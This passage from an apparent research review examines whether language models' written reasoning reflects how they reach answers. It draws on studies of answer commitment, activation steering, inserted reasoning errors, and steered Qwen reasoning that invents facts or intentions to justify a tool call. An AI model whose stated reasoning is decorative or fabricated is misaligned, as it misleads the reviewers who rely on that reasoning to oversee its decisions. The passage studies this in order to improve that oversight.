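GPT-OSS-20B may also settle on its answers later than other models. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off models' reasoning after each sentence, made them answer, and looked for the sentence that raised their confidence most. The answer hardly changed after that sentence, which came 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning in GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the task, and only 13% to 23% in a Gemma 4 model. A vector taken before the reasoning would have less influence on an answer that forms halfway through. However, the study covered only questions where reasoning had improved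 the output, so its figures may not apply to easy questions about anachronisms.

### Early answers that can still change

Even when a probe can predict a model's answer before the model writes its reasoning, misleading reasoning can still change that answer. Cox and colleagues tested this by editing the reasoning instead of the activations. On questions about anachronisms, deleting the reasoning changed only 2% to 14% of correct answers, so the models rarely needed it. Replacing the reasoning with similar text that implied the opposite answer changed 52% to 78% of correct answers.

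On social questions, where the probe was just as accurate, misleading reasoning changed only 10% to 38% of answers. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show how easily an answer can be changed. If the model's early choice had fixed its final answer, the misleading reasoning would not have changed any answers.

In the study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, steering also left most answers unchanged (72%, or 81% when the text was held fixed). At a slightly lower strength, it shifted the margin between the two answers by an average of 70% of its original size, so a typical answer moved closer to the boundary without crossing it. Answers that did not change under this steering might still change under a different intervention.

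Jo studied an early answer that the model reached without anyone inserting it. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies, although the car has to be there to be washed. Reasoning first rarely helped, but it preceded 9 of the 10 correct answers. Jo then used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to read Qwen's activations just before Qwen made its recommendation. The reading was "walk" in 5 of 6 replies that went on to say "drive". Six replies are too few to tell whether Qwen changed its answer at the last moment or the reading did not reflect its answer.

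### Written reasoning as a check on the decision

A model's written reasoning does not prove how it reached its decision, and neither does its account of what would change that decision. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested how much the written reasoning affects the answer by inserting an error into one step of correct reasoning and letting Gemma-2-9B continue. The final answer became wrong in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. On easy questions, the model usually reached the same answer despite the error, so the written steps revealed little about what the answer depended on.

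This seems to conflict with the results on the anachronism questions, where models did not need their reasoning but often followed misleading reasoning. The difference may be that Jia and Mu changed one step and let the model recover, while Cox and colleagues replaced all of the reasoning and asked for the answer immediately.

The position of an error matters too. When Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning after the point where its answer had settled, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they altered numbers up to that point, it stayed the same in only 61%. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the answer surviving later changes, because the model still had all of its earlier reasoning in that test but had only the altered part in the other.

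Repeated checking in the text is weak evidence of a careful decision. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) found that three 32-billion-parameter models proposed only one answer in 84% to 89% of their reasoning texts, though they typically stated it five to nine times. Steering the models along a direction for confidence added or removed more than four statements of the answer on average, with little loss of accuracy. A text with many rechecks may therefore reflect low confidence rather than a real search for alternatives.

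Reading the reasoning can still expose some flips. In the tool experiment, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play the song, while the steered model concluded that it should set the volume to 100. Two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of Qwen's flips toward calling a tool on When2Call, and they judged that the steered reasoning had invented facts, values or intentions in 53 of them.

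As with the records in the hiring audit, a reviewer therefore has to check the premises against the original case, then check that the answer follows from them. When two documents conflict, the reviewer has to read both, because the answer may not mention the conflict. Passing both checks shows only that the decision can be justified. The model might have made the same decision even if the reasons had been different.
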